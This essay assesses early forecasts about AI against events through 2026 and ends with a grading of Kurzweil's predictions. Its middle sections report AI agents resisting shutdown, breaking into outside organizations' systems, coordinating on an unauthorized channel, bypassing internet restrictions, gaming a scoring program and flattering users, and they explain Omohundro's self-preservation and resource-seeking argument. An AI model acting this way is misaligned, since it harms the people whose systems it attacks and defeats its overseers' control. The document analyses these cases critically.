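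Yudkowsky has also claimed credit for predicting that generality, saying that Hanson did not expect anything like GPT-3. The essay reports that a search of the debate's 700 pages found no clear prediction of it by Yudkowsky either. He did argue that a machine able to do biological research would need a mind that could learn many other jobs, and the broad skills of current models fit this quite well.

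The number of insights required mattered to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson because a basement team could plausibly find Yudkowsky's ten, but not thousands. Modern AI can be described with about five: backpropagation, graphics chips, the transformer, next-word prediction on a huge scale, and reinforcement on checkable tasks. Although that count is close to Yudkowsky's, each of the five needed a great many small improvements before it worked well. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, attributed GPT-4's advance over GPT-3 to hundreds of such improvements. Hanson therefore has the better record on whether a basement team could find everything needed.

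The race has been close. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combination of tests, scored Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra equally at 53 in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026). By the end of that month, another Anthropic model led with 58. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, said its latest model, which anyone can download, scored 46.3, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026). Google, Meta, xAI and several other Chinese companies also build large models. None of these companies resembles a small team in a basement, and the money required has excluded such teams from the frontier.

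None of it settles the main question, because Yudkowsky's leap begins only when an AI can do most of the work of improving AI.

### How much AI research AI now does

The companies say their systems are doing more of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The 26% of research and development that Claude "leads" includes more than writing code, as does the work of OpenAI's "research intern".

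These figures are compatible with a modest gain in speed. Suppose the 26% measured researchers' time, and the work Claude now leads took people no time. The same staff could then do about 1.35 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.74). The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the remaining 74%, or smaller, because people still supervise Claude, but 1.35 is far from a hundredfold leap. If the share kept rising as it has, from under 1% to 26% in six months, Yudkowsky's scenario would come closer. The same calculation gives a factor of 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%, so most of the speedup would come from the last few per cent.

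Outside researchers have found that those last parts are the hardest for AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and more capable models have appeared since, but they suggest that counting lines of code overstates how much of the research AI can do.

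In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), an interview recorded in July, the philosopher Toby Ord makes this distinction central to his comparison of the old and new pictures of self-improvement. In Yudkowsky's version, one program repeatedly rewrites its own code and reaches superintelligence before anyone can intervene. The loop now under way is gradual and involves thousands of researchers and many AI systems, with the systems taking over coding and simple experiments first. Coding may not be what limits progress, because somebody also has to choose the experiments, notice which conceptual problems matter and invent new designs. Ord thought AI had not shown it could do those things.

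He also doubts that training will supply every missing skill at the same rate. Models improved quickly at mathematics and programming because they can attempt a problem repeatedly and have a computer check the answer. To learn to run a café this way, a model might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Research lies between the two, since a computer can check whether a new training method works, but only after an experiment that may be slow and expensive.

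Ord concludes that self-improvement will probably not cause an intelligence explosion, and that progress may level off as the problems get harder. But he does not rule an explosion out. If AI research turns out to be mostly making small changes and keeping whatever works, current methods might be enough to automate it, and progress could then be very fast.

In that case, Hanson's evidence from the present race would lose much of its force. While progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. But if progress accelerates sharply at some point, according to Wiblin's summary of Ord's view, the first laboratory to reach that point could gain the equivalent of many years on its rivals, even if they had been close behind until then. The narrow gaps between laboratories in 2026 show that none has reached such a point, but one may still lie ahead.

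## Claims about importance and danger

A forecaster can be right about what thinking machines will do even if they are wrong about how people will build them. The early writers made five claims about the consequences of machine intelligence: it would matter more than other technologies; capable systems would seek resources and resist limits, whatever their goal; human values would be hard to specify; developers would race one another; and the outcome could be human extinction. Admirers and critics tend to grade these claims as one, but a reader can accept some and reject others, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much better for some than for others.

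### More than another invention

Vinge made the boldest version of the first claim when he compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. He argued that other animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out ideas in their heads. Machines that did this much faster still would be as far ahead of us as we are of other animals. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, agreed that superintelligence would be unlike any other tool, because it would do the inventing from then on.

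But early writers did not always put AI first. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom tentatively ranked the ways humanity might come to a sudden end. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a simulation and someone switches it off. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030.

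Vinge's choice of technology now looks better than Bostrom's ranking or Joy's list. Molecular assemblers do not exist, and AI has become a matter for heads of state. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*), and the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). But Vinge also made a claim about the size of the change, and nothing in the world economy yet resembles the industrial revolution, let alone the arrival of a new form of life.

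Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought the prospect rested on a confusion between real computers and ideal ones. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he accepted that hardware was improving exponentially but denied that software was. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken an hour to index his files for searching, and his new one, though far faster, took all night. One reason is that the work in many tasks grows faster than the amount of data. Suppose that over a decade a computer becomes 100 times as fast and its owner collects 100 times as much data. If the work grows with the square of the data, there is 10,000 times as much of it, and the job takes 100 times as long.

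Lanier also called software "brittle", because it breaks before it bends and each new layer has to accommodate the faults of the old ones. He saw no sign that anyone could write a program clever enough to design its own successors. He thought faster chips would not solve this without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

That condition matters because something like it happened when companies began training neural networks instead of writing intelligent programs by hand. Lanier had complained that software has to be perfect in a universe that favors statistics, and the method that worked is statistical. He had also mocked colleagues for expecting a neural network running on Linux to grow until it had a moment of insight and rewrote its operating system. Today's networks do mostly run on Linux, but none has rewritten its operating system. His own forecast has fared worse. He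 imagined a "planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone alive would work on maintaining bad software, but AI now writes most of the new code at one AI company.

One of Lanier's lesser points has aged very well. He doubted that the arrival of a superior machine mind would be obvious, because people are so bad at judging minds unlike their own, and people in 2026 disagree about whether AGI has arrived. He also suspected that a computer might pass for human partly because people had lowered their standards to suit it.

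John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied to Joy's article within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", taking the first step and assuming that the rest were trivial. They were right that nanotechnology was still almost wholly on the drawing board and that physical robots would long remain clumsy and frustrating.

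They were badly wrong about language and learning, at least on the timescale that mattered to Joy. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence or common sense of a five-year-old, and that artificial life would be no threat until it could do things like enter a debate or engineer a cartel. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, objected more carefully that faster chips need not become smarter ones. Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, answered that machines were already getting smarter. Kurzweil's prediction was more accurate, although Dertouzos reasoned better, since speed alone does not guarantee intelligence.

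### Seeking resources and resisting limits

Vinge had argued in 1993 that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Ten years of the prisoner's planning would take about five minutes of the masters' time, so the prisoner would surely find a way out. This explains how a machine might escape, but not why one with a harmless job would try.

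In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". He illustrated the argument with a robot that only plays chess in a short lecture in March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

His argument starts from a system that chooses whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. Improving its own software is unusually useful because the benefit lasts for the rest of its existence. But a careless change could alter its goal, making it pursue something else from then on. The system therefore has reason to study itself closely and state its goal precisely before changing anything.

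It also has reason to make its preferences consistent. Omohundro described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If that person will pay $10 for each move to a preferred city, three moves return him to where he started, $30 poorer. According to a theorem from economics, an agent can avoid all such traps only by behaving as if it assigned every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to move towards this ideal and then to protect their utilities from interference.

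The robot would resist being switched off because staying on raises its expected number of wins. Suppose it can expect to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if it doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off. Its expected total is 900 wins. If blocking the switch cuts the chance to 1%, the total rises to 990. A system that counts only wins will block the switch unless its designers penalize doing so by more than 90 wins. Extra computers and energy would also raise the total, and the goal includes no limit on taking other people's. Omohundro expected barriers to fail because a capable system would treat each one as another problem to solve. For example, if its makers made it averse to changing its own code, it might build a second system to do the work.

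Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, thought it nearly certain that a system of ordinary design *could* develop the drives, but said that further assumptions were needed to show that it very likely *would*. People are intelligent, yet they often do not seek power or try to become more rational. They also avoid losing much money to their inconsistencies, so a machine with similar habits would have little reason to become a perfect maximizer. It might even judge the change dangerous, because a maximizer sacrifices everything that its formula leaves out. A goal as complicated as human morality might also not produce the same behaviour as a goal of winning at chess.

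Experiments in 2025 found some of the predicted behaviour but left its cause in doubt. Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous abilities in AI, told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down during a series of mathematics problems. In seven of 100 runs, the model sabotaged the shutdown program. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then showed that the resistance disappeared when the instructions included one clear sentence giving the shutdown priority over the problems. The model had probably treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its work, which is a mild form of Omohundro's mechanism.

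The incidents of 2026 were much more serious because they took place outside the laboratory. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

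Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organizations during tests since April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic had misconfigured those tests, which makes the breaches weaker evidence of a drive. A British government institute came closer to a measurement by running OpenAI's Astra in a full simulation with the company's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

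These cases strongly support the weaker claim that Armstrong and colleagues identified. They also support part of the stronger one, because the behaviour appeared in systems from two companies without anyone asking for it, and the more capable of the two models in the British test showed it more often. But Astra stayed within its assignment in about 70% of runs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly every system must have this tendency. These agents also lacked the architecture Omohundro expected. They had no explicit table of utilities to protect, and the incidents don't clearly show that they were guarding their goals against change.

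METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, a motive that fits another part of Omohundro's lecture better. He had warned that a chess robot told to maximize its internal count of wins might stop playing and just increase the count. He thought designers could avoid this by stating the goal in terms of what they wanted to happen in the world. Developers in 2026 cannot state goals that way, so a model can learn during training to pursue the score.

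Vinge's argument about confinement assumed more capability than escape required. He imagined a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its guards, but the agents of 2026 got out even though they were generally less capable than the people who built their enclosure.

### Understanding and caring

The third claim has caused the most argument, because the people who made it and their critics disagree about what was claimed. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) rejected giving a machine a fixed list of moral rules. He wanted the machine to treat its programmers' statements as evidence about the right goals, and to keep correcting itself. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, drafted in 2006, described how a learned goal could also go wrong. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training a machine to recognize human happiness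 from faces and voices, then using that recognition as the basic motive of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

In another of his illustrations, a man asks a genie to get his mother out of a burning building, and the genie obeys by throwing her out of it. The man also wanted her alive and unhurt. To state his wish fully, he would have to include many such conditions.

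When asked how to rescue someone's mother, GPT-4 takes for granted that she should survive. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023), a researcher and writer on AI, argued that this should count against Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He said they had wrongly thought it would be hard to obtain an explicit function that people could consult and that would judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. GPT-4 nearly provides one, because anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask whether the outcome is good. Barnett acknowledged that the MIRI researchers had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

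Barnett's best evidence comes from Nate Soares, who long ran MIRI. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, he described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, and blamed the flood on everything Mickey's instructions had left out. He also presented choosing the goal and getting the machine to pursue it as two separate parts of the problem, and said both needed critical work.

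Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He said he had always distinguished between a machine's knowledge, which he considered theoretically straightforward, and its preferences, which he considered hard to shape. On his account, the genie story shows how much information a wish contains, and therefore how much has to get into the machine's preferences exactly right, even if that information is already somewhere in its knowledge. Soares likewise said that "the hard bit is in making it care".

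Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of doubting a superintelligence's understanding, which was the claim Yudkowsky was refuting. The discussion then turned to whether GPT-4's good answers could help control a stronger machine. One defender of MIRI compared the idea to having the machine dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good, arguing that this instruction is also very short and nobody thinks it solves anything. Others objected that a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing of the situation, whereas a language model inside the system could share all the system's knowledge and judge every decision.

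A second question was when the understanding would come. Barnett quoted one of Yudkowsky's colleagues, who admitted that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected machines to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Researchers have already had years to work with this understanding. If it had arrived only with superintelligence, nobody could have used it to prepare. One participant suggested making systems reason in ordinary language so that people can read the reasoning. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a small example of how this helps, since the agents had left behind tens of thousands of messages and files.

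Barnett is right on the narrow historical point. MIRI's writers presented the extraction of human preferences as a serious difficulty in its own right, and learning from human text made it much easier than they suggested. But events since he wrote mostly support the part of their argument that he did not refute. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model flattered its users. The company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings in training, which was Hibbard's proposal on a small scale and had a similar fault. The model could have explained what was wrong with flattery. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so against their instructions, and current models can readily explain why breaking into a stranger's computers is wrong.

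Whether such systems "care" about anything depends partly on what the word means. Vojta Kovařík, who defended MIRI's position in the discussion, said that current models do care about people's preferences and about their own restrictions. In his view, the problem was always to make powerful systems care *robustly*, so that they behave well in new situations and under much greater pressure to succeed. He said he would change his mind if he saw a model that nobody could talk out of its restrictions, even without extra filters, which is a more useful test than asking what GPT-4 really wants.

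### Racing and pausing

Vinge made the strongest version of the fourth claim. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got them first. He also argued that safety rules strict enough to restrain a machine would make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous models.

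Joy drew his evidence from the history of the atomic bomb. The physicists at Los Alamos started work because they feared Hitler would build one first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered. Joy attributed this mainly to momentum, because the first test was close. After the war, an American plan for international control of atomic energy failed at the United Nations, and within ten years both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. He expected the new technologies to be harder to restrain because companies were developing them for profit in a global market, whereas governments had kept nuclear weapons in their own laboratories.

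Brown and Duguid drew the opposite lesson from nuclear power. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had promised a small reactor in every home. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties then slowed the industry "to a crawl". Genetically modified crops had seemed just as unstoppable in 1999, until consumers began boycotting them. Brown and Duguid developed the argument in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They granted that Joy had found a real problem but said that technological prophets made it look unavoidable by ignoring its social setting.

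For most of the period since, events supported Vinge and Joy. Several companies now compete within a few points of one another, and spending has reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The clearest sign came from Anthropic, whose policy now reflects Vinge's argument about competition. The company had promised to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it withdrew the promise and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

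The July attack led the companies to stop some of their work. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had suspended one kind of training for its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another OpenAI agent got round the limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused all other training and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI also shelved the public release of Astra's successor, which had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new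 AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

Some of the industry's leaders also asked for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to bring in outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. He and six companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside audits.

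The people with the most to gain from AI now constantly publicize its dangers, so Joy was wrong that there was no profit in doing so. The pauses also show that companies can stop despite competition. But the pauses were much more limited than what happened to nuclear power. Each company stopped for weeks at a time, mainly because of failures in its own systems, and several rivals carried on. The social forces Brown and Duguid described have begun to have an effect, but they have not yet slowed the industry as a whole.

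Vinge's prediction about a ban remains untested, because no government has tried one. His prediction about safety rules has so far failed. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI refuse many dangerous requests and still score well above the models that anyone can download and strip of their restrictions.

### Extinction

The claim that AI could cause human extinction is untested. No AI has come close to killing everyone, so events have not confirmed the claim, but our survival does not count against it because no superintelligence exists.

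Early writers differed in how strongly they stated the danger. Vinge called physical extinction "one possibility" and thought there might be worse. He imagined minds roughly equal to ours surviving as components of larger systems, with some of those minds so narrowly focused that we would consider them insane. Moravec, whom Joy quotes, expected robots to displace people as North America's placental mammals displaced most of South America's marsupials after a land bridge joined the continents. He thought the robots' industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live, though taxes on the robots might support everyone in comfort for a long time. Yudkowsky's chapter gave the now standard version, in which the machine kills us without malice to use our atoms for something else.

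The numbers from this period are less useful than they look because they cover every danger, from plagues to nanotechnology, rather than AI alone. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who thought we had "a better than even chance of making it through". Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%.

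The other four claims together do not establish this one. For AI to kill everyone, somebody must build a superintelligence, its goals must conflict with human survival, people must fail to stop it, and the result must be death rather than some lesser loss of control. A person who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 41% (0.8⁴). A second person who gives each step 50% arrives at 6%. The incidents of 2026 are mainly evidence about the second step. If the second person raised that step from 50% to 80% because of them, the total would rise from 6% to 10%. That is a substantial change, but this person would still think extinction unlikely, and the incidents would be consistent with that view.

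Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build computers for the job. Bostrom used a similar example in 2002, in which a machine turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked the question. In November 2026 a mathematician and an AI announced a proof of the hypothesis, and no such catastrophe occurred. Machines can evidently do superhuman mathematics without unlimited resources or the ability to seize them. This was only a partial test of the scenario, because the AI that worked on the proof lacked the ability to overpower humanity that Minsky and Bostrom had in mind for a machine with reason to use it.

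Such warnings are also hard to grade because they may help prevent the disasters they predict. Brown and Duguid thought Malthus's warnings about famine and H. G. Wells's about runaway technology had done so by alarming people into action. If warnings about AI have the same effect, the people who gave them will seem to have been wrong.

### Muehlhauser's assessment by AI

After the Hugging Face attack, Luke Muehlhauser asked how prescient the early AI safety writers had been. He ran MIRI in the early 2010s, so he was asking about his own circle. In August 2026 he gave Anthropic's Claude models four documents: Yudkowsky's risk chapter, Omohundro's paper, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and a 2013 conversation that included Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Amodei. He asked the models how accurate each document seemed and which of its claims were most clearly false, then had them check their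 own findings.

Muehlhauser concluded that Yudkowsky's chapter and Bostrom's book were both mostly right about the shape of the problem and mostly wrong about the shape of the technology. According to the models' assessments, some of Omohundro's drives have now appeared, but in systems unlike the ones he expected. Their main conclusion about the 2013 conversation was that Yudkowsky was both its most wrong and its most prescient participant.

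AI models wrote all of these assessments, and Muehlhauser said he had not vetted them. The models were presumably trained on a lot of writing by the people they were assessing, and Amodei runs the company that makes the models. Muehlhauser also chose the documents after a dramatic event that seemed to prove them right, and he included none of the sceptics. A fairer test would ask the same questions about Lanier's manifesto and Brown and Duguid's reply, without telling the models what prompted the exercise.

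## Item-by-item grading of Ray Kurzweil's predictions

Ray Kurzweil left hundreds of dated predictions to check, while most early forecasters left only a few. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in the present tense, and readers have since graded the predictions for the first two years. Kurzweil gave himself a score of 86%, while a programmer who graded an overlapping list gave him 7%.

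Most of the predictions are about laptops, schools, roads, warfare, business and medicine, and few are about thinking machines. The grades therefore measure Kurzweil's judgement of technology in general better than his 2029 date for human-level AI. The grades also depend heavily on each grader's rules.

### Kurzweil marks his own work

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions for that year and that picking out seven was unfair. By his count 89 were entirely correct, 13 were "essentially correct", three were partly correct, two were about ten years early, and one, a joke, was wrong. The first two groups make up 102 of the 108, or 94%. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, recounted the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010).

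By October the number of predictions had grown. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 for 2009 in the same book. He marked 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and three wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%, the figure his admirers still quote. The outcomes for 2009 had not changed, but his score fell eight points because he had divided the text differently.

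Kurzweil graded a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years. He counted these predictions as successes because the book had dated its predictions by decade, and because his critics had said he was off by decades or centuries rather than a few years, or that the thing would never happen.

One of Kurzweil's near misses was his prediction that a supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second in 2009. IBM was building such a machine for 2012. The fastest machine at the end of 2009 performed about 1.8 quadrillion, so the forecast was three years early, or too high by a factor of eleven. Both are measures of the same miss, because the top speed was roughly doubling every year, but the miss sounds much smaller when given in years.

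Kurzweil's own reason for forecasting weakens his defence. He had noticed that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and he wanted to know when to launch his own, which requires getting the year right. Rennie made the same point about anyone who had built a business in the 1990s on Kurzweil's predictions of "cybernetic chauffeurs" or real-time speech translation.

### Armstrong's volunteers

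Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, did not trust any of the ratings he found online. He drew ten of the 2009 predictions at random and judged five of them true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. Then he asked for help. (Armstrong and colleagues also made the book one of their five case studies in 2014.)

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, from January 2013, nine volunteers graded 172 statements about 2009 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), though most graded only part of the list. Of their grades, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, with 30% on the true side and 57% on the false side. Armstrong thought even 30% was far better than chance for claims this specific, though nobody has worked out what score chance would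 give. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment, which seems fair.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019. His *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) divided the text into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers returned 3,078 marks. He told them to judge the world of 2019 and to ignore both the pandemic that had just begun and how easy a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the rounded totals: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

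About a quarter of the marks were favourable and two-thirds were unfavourable, much worse than the even split for 2009. The two predictions with the best average marks were that the "human underclass" would still be an issue and that privacy would remain a political problem despite strong encryption. Armstrong argued that both were less obvious in 1999 than they look now. Neither depends on Kurzweil's theory that computing improves exponentially and drives progress in other technologies.

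### Luu's strict count

Dan Luu, a programmer, graded Kurzweil in 2022 as part of a comparison of well-known futurists, nearly all of whom did badly. He used a list from Wikipedia that Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's co-founder at Singularity University, had cited to support the 86% figure. The list mixes predictions for 2009 and 2019 with some from Kurzweil's earlier book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. Luu read each prediction as written, required every part of it to be true, and left out those he thought too vague to judge. Of the remaining 59, four (7%) passed. Adding three more that a reader might reasonably count as correct would make it seven of 62 (11%).

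Luu also reanalyzed Armstrong's data and objected that the 12% people quote is a share of the marks, not of the predictions. When he averaged the marks for each statement, only three of the 105 rounded to 1 ("true"), and 32 rounded to 5 ("false"). By this measure, Kurzweil's success rate for 2019 falls to 3%, but his rate of clear failure also falls, from 52% to 30%.

Averaging has this effect because disagreement pushes every score towards the middle. If three-quarters of the volunteers mark a statement 1 and the rest mark it 5, its average is 2, or "weakly true". Luu was right that 12% does not mean the panel accepted one prediction in eight, but he went too far in calling the totals meaningless because volunteers had skipped items. Twenty-four volunteers marked the whole list and supplied 82% of the marks, and Armstrong found that removing the four who had left gaps did not change the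 results to two significant figures.

### Why the marks differ

Much of the gap comes from compound sentences. Kurzweil predicted that "intelligent roads" would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list treats this as two statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half the credit for a sentence whose only interesting claim was false. Under Luu's rule, the whole sentence would count as wrong.

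Requiring every part of a prediction to be right can lower the score sharply. Suppose a sentence makes three claims, each with a 42% chance of being right, the rate Armstrong's first group found. If the claims are independent, all three come true 7% of the time (0.42³). This matches Luu's figure only by coincidence, since he used a different list and the claims in a sentence tend to succeed or fail together. But one reader of Armstrong's ten-item trial got a similarly low score for Kurzweil on the same items, 10% to 20%, by requiring every part to be right, and admitted that grading sentence by sentence would have raised it.

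Graders also disagree about how generously to read a prediction. Kurzweil predicted computers with sharp displays in sizes ranging from rings, pins and credit cards up to thin books. In his review, he marked this "essentially correct", citing electronic books and a music player not much larger than a credit card. Luu marked Wikipedia's version of the prediction wrong because book-sized devices existed but ring- and pin-sized ones did not. A grader who scored each of the four sizes separately could give the prediction a quarter of the credit.

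Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked in a network. He got near a dozen for 2009 by imagining someone with a phone, a camera, a music player and a headset, sitting at a desk with a computer and a printer. He added that chips with several processing cores would soon take the total past twelve. One of Armstrong's readers replied that a chip with four cores is still one computer. Kurzweil's evidence that computers were "embedded in clothing" included a range of jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets.

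Words like "common" made his predictions even easier to defend. He had said that three-dimensional chips, with circuits stacked in layers, would be commonly used by 2009, and he defended this by saying that most image sensors contained them. But in the same passage he quoted a forecast that the newest kind of stacked chip would have 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. IEEE Spectrum called the technology a niche product. Kurzweil seems to have meant that such chips were on sale in quantity, while his critics took him to mean that most electronics would contain one. The same dispute arose over phones that translate speech. Kurzweil pointed to apps that appeared in the last months of 2009, but Luu thought the technology was hopeless even in 2010.

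Finally, the graders counted different predictions. The first two successes in Kurzweil's review, that people mainly use portable computers and that these have become lighter and thinner, are nearly a single trend. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that a forecaster could make a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and they would all be right or wrong together. The list that Luu used leaves out one of Kurzweil's best predictions, that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which Deep Blue did in 1997. It also omits his prediction that people would live past 100 on average by 2019.

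The statement with the largest share of "cannot decide" marks, from just over 46% of the volunteers, was that the brain has many specialized regions, each with its own pattern of connections. Anatomists had known this long before 1999. Kurzweil included it as background, but because he wrote the whole chapter in the present tense, Armstrong's method counted it as a forecast.

### Software and everything else

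None of these graders published separate scores for AI, but sorting the items by subject gives a different result. The table shows grades for a selection of the predictions for 2019, each judged by its plain meaning, as of 2019 and as of the end of 2026.

| Subject | Prediction for 2019 | In 2019 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and software | People routinely use translation machines in conversation | Partly true | Mostly true |
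| AI and software | People begin to form deep relationships with automated personalities | Rare | True |
| AI and software | Computers make their own art and music in every field | Mostly experiments | True |
| AI and software | Most computing goes to neural networks and genetic algorithms | False | Plausible for neural networks, false for genetic algorithms |
| AI and software | Simulated teachers do most of the teaching | False | False |
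| AI and robotics | Computers do most of the driving | False | False |
| Hardware | Circuits made of carbon nanotubes are common | False | False |
| Hardware | A $4,000 computer matches the brain | False | Depends on the arithmetic |
| Virtual reality | Phone calls routinely include convincing three-dimensional images | False | False |
| Biology | Average life expectancy exceeds 100 | False | False |

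Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality did worst. Armstrong's volunteers agreed unanimously on only five of the 105 statements, all about virtual reality, and marked all five false. Besides the phone calls, Kurzweil had expected virtual visitors that people could mistake for real ones, a fully convincing sense of touch, and virtual sex that many people preferred to ordinary sex even when a partner was nearby. He therefore lost several marks for one mistaken belief about headsets and touch. None of the five predictions has come true since.

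In biology, Kurzweil overstated how fast life expectancy was rising and assumed that the rise would accelerate. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would be growing by more than a year every year, so the average person's remaining life would stop shrinking. Luu found that the actual rate at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

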